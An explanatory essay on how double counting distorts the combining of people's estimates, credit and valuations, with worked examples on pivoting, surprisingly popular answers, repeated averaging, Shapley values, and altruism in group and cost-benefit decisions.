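A wrong assumption does little harm in this example, with two people, but it matters a lot with a large group. Ann and Ben also need to know the precisions and which evidence they share, or their predictions will mislead Cat. If she can ask what the studies found, she should. *Tell Me Why* (2025) looks at how to reward people for giving their reasons as well as their estimates, in settings where a prediction market would not combine their information well.

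### Pivoting in larger groups

Palley and Soll (2019), in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information is Shared*, developed this use of predictions into a method called pivoting, which starts from the average estimate and moves away from the average prediction. Suppose everyone in a group has read the study that found 0, and each has also read a different study that found 12.

| People | Average estimate | What the evidence supports |
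|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 8 |
| 5 | 6 | 10 |
| 20 | 6 | 11.4 |
| 100 | 6 | 11.9 |

Adding people doesn't improve the average at all, because each of them brings the shared study along again.

In practice, some people may have no private evidence. If p is the share who do, f is the average estimate and g is the average prediction, the best estimate for a large group is

f + (f − g) / (pw)

The person combining the estimates usually doesn't know p or w. Palley and Soll therefore suggest a "minimal pivot", f + (f − g), the smallest correction the formula allows. It gives 9 in the example. *Neutral Pivoting* (Rilling, 2024) doubles the correction, which gives 12.

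Rilling's algebra shows why doubling is fairly safe in a large group. A correction of k × (f − g) multiplies the error that comes from shared evidence by 1 − kpw. Since pw lies between 0 and 1, this factor stays between −1 and 1 when k is 2, so the correction can't make that error larger, though a higher k could. In the example, pw is one half, so the minimal pivot halves the error and the doubled pivot removes it. But with only Ann and Ben, the doubled pivot overshoots the right answer of 8 by 4. Rilling also finds that the doubled pivot performs poorly in real groups of about five.

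Rilling compared the methods on data from twelve sets of experiments. The table shows typical errors (root mean squared) for five of those sets, each in its own units.

| Task | Simple average | Minimal pivot | Doubled pivot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calories in pictured food | 419 | 399 | 382 |
| Grocery prices | 8.9 | 8.3 | 7.8 |
| Bias of a coin, everyone has a private sample | 7.5 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Bias of a coin, some people have a private sample | 12.8 | 10.7 | 9.4 |
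| Bias of a coin, some people have the same extra sample | 9.3 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

Both pivots beat the simple average in all twelve sets, though the improvement in the last row is not statistically significant. The largest gains came from coin experiments that Palley and Soll designed to match their theory. For calories, the minimal pivot reduced the error by only 5% and the doubled one by 9%. The best correction, calculated with hindsight, was more than twice as large as the minimal one in nine of the sets and more than five times as large in six, so even the doubled pivot usually corrected too little. One reason may be that people predict each other's answers badly. If so, the best correction for one task is a poor guide to the next.

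### Answers that are more popular than expected

A similar comparison works for yes-or-no questions. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) ask people to vote and to predict how others will vote, then choose the answer that gets more votes than predicted, which they call the "surprisingly popular" answer.

When asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most people said "yes" and expected nearly everyone to agree. Those who answered "no" expected to be in the minority. "Yes" won the vote, but "no" got more votes than people had predicted, so the method correctly chose "no". When people were asked whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, "yes" got more votes than predicted, so the method correctly chose "yes".

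Asking people how confident they are would not be enough. Prelec and colleagues construct a model of the two questions in which ideal reasoners give the same votes with the same confidence on both.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share who vote "yes" | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who vote "yes" | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who vote "no" | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of the "yes" share | 81% | 42% |
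| Correct answer | No | Yes |

Any rule that uses only the first three rows must give the same answer to both questions, so it gets one of them wrong.

Across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge, where most predictions were close to an even split and so seldom overturned the majority. On the 290 questions where people also gave their confidence, the method made 24.2% fewer errors than a vote weighted by confidence.

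The art prices show how counting shared evidence repeatedly leads to errors. Everyone knows that few works sell for more than $30,000, so people tend to guess low when they don't recognise a piece. For a work worth $100,000, the average art professional had a 30% chance of pricing it above $30,000, but the chance that a majority did so was only 10%. The surprisingly popular method in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%.

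Prelec and colleagues claim only that their method selects the answer that best fits the available evidence, which may be misleading. People could also manipulate the result by predicting few votes for the answer they favour, although payments for accurate predictions can discourage this. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) reports that a later variant using people's stated probabilities, called "surprisingly confident", is significantly better at combining predictions. Further refinements have brought only mild improvements.

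### How many orders of belief are enough

These methods use people's estimates and what they expect others to estimate. Cat could also ask what Ann thinks Ben expects Ann to say, and so on. *The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs* (Chen, Mueller-Frank and Pai, 2026) shows that in a finite group with a common prior, the complete hierarchies of beliefs are enough to work out the probability they jointly support. Cat doesn't need to know the prior or what signals people might have seen.

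The proof shows how Cat can reconstruct the prior. Ann's hierarchy implies the probability she assigns to each hierarchy Ben might have, and each of those implies the probabilities he would assign to Ann's possible hierarchies. Cat can link these relative probabilities to recover the prior over every situation that anyone thinks possible, or thinks someone else might think possible. She then updates this prior on the hierarchies that Ann and Ben actually reported.

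This gives her the best estimate from the pooled evidence, though it may still be wrong, provided that each hierarchy could have come from only one signal. The condition fails for the two fair coins discussed earlier, because Ann's hierarchy is the same whichever side her coin shows. Cat wouldn't learn what either of them saw, however many times she asked.

No fixed number of orders is enough in general. The table is condensed from an example that Chen, Mueller-Frank and Pai adapt from the economist Barton Lipman. Ann sees one of three signals, A1 to A3, and Ben sees one of B1 to B3. The last two columns list two different common priors, and Cat doesn't know which one Ann and Ben have.

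| Ann sees | Ben sees | Project | First prior | Second prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | B1 | Succeeds | 25% | 10% |
| A1 | B2 | Succeeds | 0 | 10% |
| A1 | B2 | Fails | 12.5% | 10% |
| A2 | B2 | Succeeds | 12.5% | 0 |
| A2 | B2 | Fails | 12.5% | 10% |
| A2 | B3 | Succeeds | 12.5% | 20% |
| A3 | B3 | Fails | 25% | 40% |

Suppose Ann sees A2 and Ben sees B2. Under both priors, Ann gives the project a two-thirds chance of success and is certain that Ben gives it one third. Ben does give it one third and is certain that Ann gives it two thirds. But their combined evidence supports a 50% chance under the first prior and no chance under the second. Asking for third-order beliefs would distinguish these two priors. However many orders Cat asks for, though, another pair of priors agrees on all those orders and still supports different answers.

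The result is less discouraging for very large groups. Suppose thousands of people judge whether a project will succeed. Ann thinks it has a 90% chance and expects an average answer of 78%. Ben thinks it has a 40% chance and expects an average of 68%. Let H be the average answer if the project is going to succeed, and L the average if it is going to fail:

0.9H + 0.1L = 78%

0.4H + 0.6L = 68%

The solution is 80% for H and 60% for L. If the actual average is 60%, Cat should conclude that the project will fail, even though the average person thinks it will probably succeed.

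Chen, Mueller-Frank and Pai prove that this method finds the truth in a large population, even when there are more than two possible answers, a case where the surprisingly popular method can fail. The method requires at least as many people with suitably different beliefs as there are possible answers, and the average belief has to depend on which answer is true. Most people's evidence also has to be nearly independent once the truth is known, so the method isn't suitable if everyone reads the same few newspapers.

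The method still has little experimental support. Students in Singapore sorted 20 digital artworks into four price ranges. The method was wrong by 1.25 ranges on average, compared with 1.5 for choosing the range that people thought most likely. The method put all four of the most expensive works in too low a range. When it only had to separate high prices from low ones, it got 12 of the 20 right and the surprisingly popular method got 10, which is not a significant difference.

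### One opinion counted many times

People often combine estimates by talking to each other, without anyone like Cat to do the algebra. In 1974 the statistician Morris DeGroot studied a simple rule for this, in which each person repeatedly replaces their estimate with a weighted average of their own latest estimate and those of the people they listen to.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cat have equally precise, independent estimates of 12, 0 and 0, so the right combined estimate is 4. Ann hears Ben's and Cat's estimates, but they hear only hers. Each person takes a simple average of their own estimate and the ones they hear.

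| Round | Ann | Ben | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 5.33 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 5.11 | 5.17 | 5.17 |
| Limit | 5.14 | 5.14 | 5.14 |

Ann has the right answer after one round and then abandons it. She treats Ben's 6 and Cat's 6 as new information, although each already gives half its weight to her own 12. In the end, her original estimate gets three sevenths of the weight and each of the others gets two sevenths. These long-run weights are like those in Golub and Morris's matching game, but here nobody wants to match anyone, so Ann's extra influence is a mistake.

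A larger group doesn't necessarily solve this. If Ann exchanges estimates with a hundred people who hear only her, her original estimate still has about a third of the weight in the final estimate. Benjamin Golub and Matthew Jackson showed in 2010 that repeated averaging leads a growing society to the truth only if the weight of its most influential member shrinks towards zero. When errors are independent and equally large, the variance of the final estimate is one person's error variance multiplied by the sum of the squared weights. This sum lies between the square of the largest weight and the largest weight itself, so the variance approaches zero exactly when the largest weight does.

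Memory is another remedy. If Ann remembers that Ben's 6 is an average of her 12 and his own estimate, she can work out that his was 0 and stay at 4. *Social Learning in a Changing World* (Frongillo, Schoenebeck and Tamuz, 2017) describes earlier work on people who remember everything they have heard and weight it correctly. They all reach the best estimate, and the number of rounds this takes is at most the number of people times the greatest distance between any two of them. People who use only the last round's estimates may never reach it. The paper also studies a quantity that keeps changing while new signals arrive. If everyone hears everyone, remembering one well-chosen number from each round is enough to match the best possible linear estimate.

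Experiments suggest that many people don't make such corrections. Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann (2019) asked people to estimate a number from several reports. In one version, one report was a single signal, and each of the others was the average of that signal and a new one. For example, if the common signal is 0 and three others are 12, people see reports of 0, 6, 6 and 6. The reports average 4.5, but the four signals average 9. Participants knew how the reports were made and could have undone the averaging, but many treated the reports as independent, a mistake called correlation neglect. Its extent varied a lot between people. Most could do the arithmetic but hadn't noticed that they needed to, and drawing their attention to the underlying signals reduced the mistake considerably.

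### Reporting an independent impression

People can avoid this double counting by saying what they thought before they took other people's opinions into account. *Independent impression*, an online wiki entry, defines the term as a belief formed without deferring to what others believe, in contrast to an "all-things-considered belief", which allows such deference. The name comes from a 2008 blog discussion.

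Suppose Ann's study gives 10 and Ben's gives 14, with equal precision. Ben hears Ann's estimate and moves to 12. If Cat averages Ann's 10 and Ben's 12, she gets 11, with three quarters of the weight on Ann's study. If Ben instead says "14 from my own study, 12 overall", Cat can average the two studies and get 12. If everyone in a queue reported both numbers, later people could keep learning from earlier ones and a cascade would be less likely.

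The practice doesn't help when people share evidence. In the first example, Ann and Ben both said 6 without deferring to each other. Their estimates were therefore independent impressions, but averaging them still counted the shared study twice. Cat needs to know what each impression is based on as well as whose it is.

She needs the same information when people have already pooled their evidence. Suppose Ann and Ben share all three studies and both say 8, while Cat has a fourth study that found 4. The two 8s should count as one estimate based on three studies, which gives (3 × 8 + 4)/4 = 7. Counting them as two separate estimates, each based on three studies, gives about 7.4.

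Independent impressions also leave out useful information, so each one is usually less accurate than a belief that takes everything into account. Da and Huang (2020), in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, found that users of a website for forecasting company earnings put less weight on their private information when they looked at more public information, including other users' forecasts. Their own forecasts improved, but the average forecast became less accurate because it included less private information. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) cites a 2011 study by Jan Lorenz and colleagues as evidence that social influence can make opinions more alike without making them more accurate.

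Ann should therefore give Cat her independent impression but use her overall belief for her own decisions. If Cat can consult only one person, she should ask for the overall belief too. Giving both numbers takes more effort, and listeners may mistake an impression for an overall belief, so Ann has to say which is which.

People may also be unable to say what they would have thought on their own. Once Ben has heard 10, he may read his own study differently, so it is safer for him to write down his estimate first. A harder problem, raised by the economist Robin Hanson in 2009, is that there is no clear line between evidence and hearsay. If one person has just looked something up in an encyclopedia and another vaguely remembers doing so years ago, it isn't obvious whether either has an impression of their own. They could avoid deciding this by naming the encyclopedia, so that anyone combining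 their estimates could count it once.

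## Adding up the values that several agents assign

Averaging makes sense when Ann and Ben are estimating the same quantity. If they report how much value each of them created, or what a project is worth to each of them, a group will usually want to add their numbers, but the sum can count the same benefit twice.

### Credit for a joint project

Suppose a project worth 100 needs both Ann and Ben. Ann says that all 100 would be lost without her, and Ben says the same about himself. Both are right, but their claims add up to 200.

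Each claim is a counterfactual value, the difference between what happens when someone acts and what would have happened otherwise. *The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert* (2018), an essay about charities, argues that both claims are correct but that adding them is a mistake. Ann's claim compares the actual world with one where she does nothing and Ben does whatever he would have done without her. Ben's claim reverses their roles. Their value as a pair is the difference between the actual world and one where neither acts, which is 100.

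The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, divides the 100 between them. If people join the project one at a time, each gets credit for the value added when they join. A person's Shapley value is their average credit over all possible joining orders. Whoever joins second gets credit for the full 100, because the project produces nothing until both have joined. Ann and Ben are each second in one of the two possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 50.

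In *Shapley values*, Sempere (2019) recommends these shares to charities and lists the properties that define them. The shares add up to the total, people who contribute equally get equal shares, someone who never adds anything gets nothing, and the shares from separate projects can be added together.

Counterfactual values can also add up to too little. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, and if either would have done it without the other, each has a counterfactual value of zero. Their Shapley values are each half the value of calculus. In another of Sempere's examples, a charity has a post worth 100 if filled, and three equally good applicants who would otherwise be idle. The charity's counterfactual value is 100 and each applicant's is 0. The charity's Shapley value is 75, because it arrives after at least one applicant in three quarters of the possible orders, and its arrival then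 creates the full value. Each applicant's Shapley value is 8⅓.

### Dividing credit and choosing what to do

Suppose four charities each spend $500 persuading the same woman to donate $1,000, and she would have given nothing if any of them had been missing. Each can truthfully report that it raised $2 for every $1 it spent, although together they spent $2,000 to raise $1,000.

Someone deciding whether to fund the fourth charity, when the other three will go ahead anyway, should use the counterfactual figure, because their $500 will produce $1,000. Someone deciding whether to fund all four should compare the total cost with the total donation, and refuse because the cost is higher. Each charity's Shapley share is $250, which is less than its $500 cost. Using the Shapley shares would therefore lead the second funder to the right decision but the first to the wrong one.

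The magazine Philosophy Now retells a similar case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A rescue will save 100 people if Ann and three others all take part, and nobody if any of them drops out. Ann could instead save 50 people elsewhere by herself. Ann's equal share of the rescue is only 25 lives, but if she leaves to save the 50, the 100 die.

Comparing 25 with 50 is somewhat misleading, because the Shapley value of 25 ignores what Ann could achieve alone. If we credit every group with the best it could do, Ann adds 100 lives when she arrives last and 50 otherwise. Her share is then ¾ × 50 + ¼ × 100 = 62.5, so she does better by joining. But this calculation already assumes that the whole group will choose the best plan.

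Ann can't always assume that. In another case Sempere discusses, she and Ben can jointly fund a project worth 15, or each can fund a separate project worth 10. If q is the chance that Ben backs the joint project, backing it is worth 15q to Ann, compared with 10 for her own project, so she should back it only if q is above two thirds. Both joining and both working separately are therefore fixed points, with total values of 15 and 20.

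Sempere argues that people who maximise counterfactual value will end up with 15, while people who compare Shapley shares of 7.5 and 10 will choose the better plan. The first claim is true only if each person expects the other to back the joint project. Comparing Shapley shares becomes bad advice once Ben has paid his half and can't get it back, because Ann would then give up 15 to produce 10. She can avoid this by treating his payment as fixed and dividing credit only among people who still have a choice. If only one person does, the Shapley value equals the counterfactual value.

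Manheim (2023), in *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*, replies that large funders usually still have a choice, because they meet repeatedly and adjust to each other's spending. He criticises the charity evaluator GiveWell for counting its grants as less valuable when they lead other funders to give less. In his view, this treats people who share its goals as opponents. He argues that funders should maximise the good that everyone does together.

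This is a good argument for cooperating, but Shapley shares still aren't a reliable way to decide what to do. A reader's reply to Manheim considers three teams that could each try to develop a vaccine. Each attempt costs 2 and has an independent 50% chance of success, and a second successful vaccine adds no value. The table shows expected value minus costs for a vaccine worth 8, as in the reply, and for one worth 6.

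| | Vaccine worth 8 | Vaccine worth 6 |
|---|---|---|
| One team tries | 2 | 1 |
| Two teams try | 2 | 0.5 |
| Three teams try | 1 | −0.75 |
| Each team's Shapley share before costs, if all three try | 2.33 | 1.75 |

If the vaccine is worth 8, each team's share is higher than its cost, so all three go ahead and the total is 1 instead of 2. If it is worth 6, each team's share is lower than its cost, so all three stay out and miss a gain of 1. A team gets the right answer from counterfactual values only if it knows what the others will do. Since the teams want the same thing, they would do better to agree on who should try.

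Shapley shares also depend on who counts as one agent. Sempere imagines a government that vaccinates 3 million people and a charity that spends $100,000 on reminders, which bring in another 500,000. The charity's share is half of the extra vaccinations, at $0.40 each. But if the government consists of ten agencies, all indispensable, the charity's share falls to one eleventh and its cost per vaccination rises to $2.20, even though its work and the results are the same.

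Finally, an estimator shouldn't discount the same contribution twice. Suppose Ann has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding an election, and the better candidate would produce $10 billion in benefits. Her vote is worth $10,000 on average. If she divides the benefits among 10 million winning voters and then multiplies by her chance of being decisive, she gets a tenth of a cent. The division and the probability are both ways of allowing for the other voters, so she should use only one of them.

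### Why groups add valuations

So far, everyone has agreed on what the outcome is worth. When people want different things, a group that acts as one has to decide how much each person's valuation counts. Harsanyi proved in 1955 that the group has to use a weighted sum if it meets three conditions. Each member must choose between gambles by their expected value. The group must do the same, using the same probabilities. And whenever every member is indifferent between two options, the group must be indifferent too. Then

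group's valuation = c₁ × Ann's valuation + c₂ × Ben's valuation + a constant

If the group also prefers any option that somebody prefers and nobody opposes, it can use positive weights for everyone.

To see why other rules fail, suppose option X is worth 10 to Ann and 0 to Ben, and option Y is worth 0 to Ann and 10 to Ben. Tossing a coin to choose between them is worth 5 to each person. A group that multiplied the two valuations would value X and Y at 0 each but the coin toss at 25. This breaks the second condition, because the expected value of a gamble can't be higher than the value of its best prize. With a weighted sum, every gamble gets the average value of its prizes.

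With equal weights, Harsanyi's sum rates the coin toss and both options as equally good. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the coin toss may be better than either option, because it gives both people a fair chance. This is a reason to doubt the second condition, which makes sense for a single person but prevents a group from caring about how it chooses.

The agents must also use the same probabilities. If Ann and Ben want to bet against each other because each expects to win, their agreement to bet is not evidence that the bet is good for them as a group. They should combine their evidence before adding their valuations.

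The theorem doesn't determine the weights, and people's choices don't either, because the unit of each person's valuation is arbitrary. One solution is to give each person's worst option a 0 and their best a 1, but this rewards exaggeration. Suppose Ann's scores for options x, y and z are 1, 0.6 and 0, and Ben's are 0.5, 1 and 0. Option y wins, by 1.6 to 1.5. If Ann claims that y is worth 0 to her, x wins instead.

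### How concern changes the weights

Suppose Ann's valuation includes half of Ben's, while his includes none of hers. If the group gives their valuations equal weight, the sum is

(Ann's payoff + ½ × Ben's payoff) + Ben's payoff = Ann's payoff + 1.5 × Ben's payoff

Ben's personal payoff now has a weight of 1.5 and Ann's has a weight of 1. Suppose the group must award one of them a prize worth 12 to Ann or 10 to Ben. If Ann gets it, she values the outcome at 12 and Ben values it at 0. If Ben gets it, Ann values the outcome at 5 and Ben values it at 10. The totals are 12 and 15, so the group gives the prize to Ben, although Ann would get more out of it and would rather have it herself. She would get it if her concern weight were below 0.2.

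If Ann and Ben cared equally about each other, both payoffs would have the same weight, and the group would rank its options as if neither cared. Unequal concern causes the distortion, which can be small. For example, suppose the eldest of five siblings has a concern weight of 0.2 for each of the others, and the other four each have a weight of 0.1 for every sibling but themselves. Solving the linear system from earlier gives the eldest's personal payoff a weight of 1.77 in the sum and each of the others' a weight of 1.94.

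Abram Demski, who writes about decision theory, objects that a group shouldn't penalise its most altruistic members. He thinks of the group as a coalition that people join for mutual benefit, and wants its rules to be fair to Ann as she was before she began to care about Ben. Like Bell and Keeney, he suggests that concern for other people should cover only their personal payoffs.

One reply is that Ann's concern for Ben justifies the lower weight. She is partly satisfied when Ben does well, so the group can help her by helping him, and ignoring part of her concern would mean ignoring part of what she wants. On this view, a group might reward people for adopting concern as a strategy, but it has no reason to reward those who simply care. This is persuasive if the aim is to satisfy as many wants as possible, but Ann still has an incentive to hide her concern, because hiding it would win her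 the prize.

Coalitions can have a similar problem with timing. Suppose a group averages its current aims with those of each new member. Ann and Ben start with half the weight each. When Cat joins, she gets half and they fall to a quarter each. When Dan joins, he gets half, Cat a quarter, and Ann and Ben an eighth each, so everyone would like to join last.

Giving all members equal weight whenever someone joins solves this, but it brings back the altruist's penalty. Suppose that before Cat joins Ann and Ben, she changes her aims to half her original aims and a quarter each of theirs. Averaging the three members' aims equally then gives her original aims a weight of one sixth, and Ann's and Ben's five twelfths each. If she had waited until after joining to care about their aims, her original aims would have had a weight of one third.

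A hostile member causes a bigger problem, because he can make the sum the same for every option. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cat care only about themselves and would each gain 10 from a project. Dan gains nothing from it, and he values every option at minus the sum of the other three's valuations. He therefore values the project at −30, and the four valuations add up to 0. The sum is also 0 for every other option, and it would still be 0 if Dan did the same with a thousand other members. Requiring unanimity doesn't help either, because Dan opposes any change that benefits the others.

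The group could give Dan a weight of zero. If the group is a coalition for mutual benefit, the others have no reason to admit him, because he gains only when they lose. Or the group could keep him and count only personal payoffs, which would make the project worth 30.

### Concern in cost-benefit analysis

Governments face the same problem when they ask people what a public project is worth to them. Suppose a project brings two people benefits of 60 each and costs them 70 each, so it loses 20 overall. Each person has a concern weight of one half for the other's personal payoff. When a survey asks what the benefits are worth to them, each includes half of the other's benefit and answers 90.

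| What the analyst counts | Benefit per person | Cost per person | Total for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal benefits and costs | 60 | 70 | −20 |
| Also concern for the other's benefit | 90 | 70 | +40 |
| Also concern for the other's cost | 90 | 105 | −30 |

The second row makes a bad project look good. Someone who cares how well the other person does should also care about what that person pays, and including both makes the loss larger.

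Bergstrom showed that, for a broad class of economies, comparing private benefits with costs is the right test of whether a project could make everyone better off, even when people care about each other. Milgrom warned in 1993 that people's answers to surveys about public goods can include their sympathy for other users, whose own valuations the analyst has already counted.

People may still unanimously support a project that fails this test. *A gentle primer on caring, including in strange senses, with applications* gives the example of two parents considering a toy that would raise their child's payoff by 10 and lower each parent's by 9. Each parent cares about the child's payoff as much as their own, but doesn't care about the other parent's. The toy is therefore worth 1 to each parent and 10 to the child, although the personal payoffs add up to −8.

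The toy is worth buying only if the parents' alternative is to do nothing. If the family can move payoffs directly between its members, the parents could instead give up 6⅓ each and give the child 12⅔, which leaves all three 2⅔ better off than with the toy. For any project whose personal payoffs add up to less than zero, a direct transfer can give each person their payoff from the project plus an equal share of the avoided loss, and everyone prefers this as long as nobody is hostile.

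The argument fails if people care about only one part of each other's lives. Suppose the project improves road safety, and each person cares about the other's safety but not about their money. Neither counts the other's cost, so the project is worth 60 + 30 − 70 = 20 to each of them. A transfer of money can't replace the project, because it doesn't make anyone safer. In the early 1990s, the economist Michael Jones-Lee concluded that a government should fully count people's concern for each other if that concern is only about safety, and leave it out if it is about overall well-being. For cases in between, he suggested that preventing a death might be worth 10 to 40% more than in a society of purely selfish people.

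An analyst therefore has to find out what people care about as well as how much they would pay. It would help to ask whether they would still support the project if everyone else had to pay for it too.

### Leaving some preferences out

Some philosophers would drop concern from the total. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), Ronald Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, about what people themselves will have or do, from external preferences, about what others will. In one of his examples, a town is choosing between a swimming pool and a theatre, and some people who never swim favour the pool because they admire athletes. Suppose 40 people want to swim, 50 want to see plays and 20 are admirers. The pool wins by 60 to 50 if the admirers count, and loses by 50 to 40 if they don't. Dworkin argued that including the admirers is a form of double counting, because the swimmers benefit from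 other people's preferences as well as their own. He was more worried about prejudice, which can reduce what some people get simply because others think less of them.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied in 1979 that nobody counts twice in such a vote. Each swimmer counts once and each admirer counts once, so leaving out the admirers means not counting them at all. Hart is right if the total measures how many people want the pool. If it measures how much people will benefit, the admirers add nothing to the total benefit, and including them gives each swimmer's benefit extra weight, as Ann's concern did for Ben's payoff.

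In 1977 Harsanyi proposed a narrower exclusion, arguing that a group should ignore antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy and malice. He reasoned that concern for everyone's interests comes from general goodwill, which can't require anyone to help one person hurt another. He later followed Dworkin in excluding all external preferences. Either rule would deal with Dan, but the narrower one requires somebody to decide which preferences are antisocial, and it leaves the altruist's penalty in place.

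Excluding all external preferences gives altruists what they want in simple cases, though it seems unfair to them too, because it ignores the wishes that people most admire. Suppose Ann gives Ben's personal payoff the same weight as her own. If they again decide who gets the prize, she values giving it to herself at 12 and giving it to Ben at 10. Adding only personal payoffs gives it to Ann, as she prefers. Adding whole valuations, which include her concern for Ben, gives it to him by 20 to 12, the outcome she likes less.

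Adding up personal payoffs works here because Ann wants for Ben what he wants for himself. If she wanted him to give up gambling and he didn't want to, the sum would leave out her wish. Some would call that a loss, and others would say Ben's gambling is none of her business.

It can also be hard to separate the two kinds of preference. A parent who wants a child to enjoy a holiday will enjoy it more if the child does, and part of that extra enjoyment is the parent's own. Dworkin recognised that people's personal preferences often depend on their external ones, as when a prejudiced student wants classmates of the same race. He didn't think a government could reliably exclude such preferences, so he argued for individual rights that protect people from decisions likely to rest on them.

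Excluding concern also causes a problem when the concern is for someone outside the group. If Ann cares about Ben and both are in the sum, his own valuation already represents him. But if she cares about refugees, animals or people not yet born, and the sum leaves them out, dropping her concern removes the only weight they had. To avoid double counting, a group should therefore first list whose payoffs it is adding, then exclude only concern for people on that list.
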